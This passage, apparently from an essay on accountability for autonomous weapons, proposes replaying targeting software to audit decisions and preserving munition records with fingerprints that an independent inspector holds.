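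Investigators should be able to run the same software again on the same inputs, with any random draws repeated. They could then remove the minibus, or replace the old map, and see whether the decision changed. This is more reliable than asking a language model why it cleared the target. To make this possible, the army would have to keep every version of the software it had used.

A munition usually destroys its own memory when it strikes, so it has to send its records back first. Jamming can prevent this just when the agents have lost contact with one another and are most likely to disagree. Other members of a swarm could store copies, but they may be munitions too. The army also controls whatever records survive, and much of their content is secret. It could give an independent inspector a digital fingerprint of each record soon after the attack. The inspector could later check that nobody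 had altered the record since then, without having to read it in the meantime.
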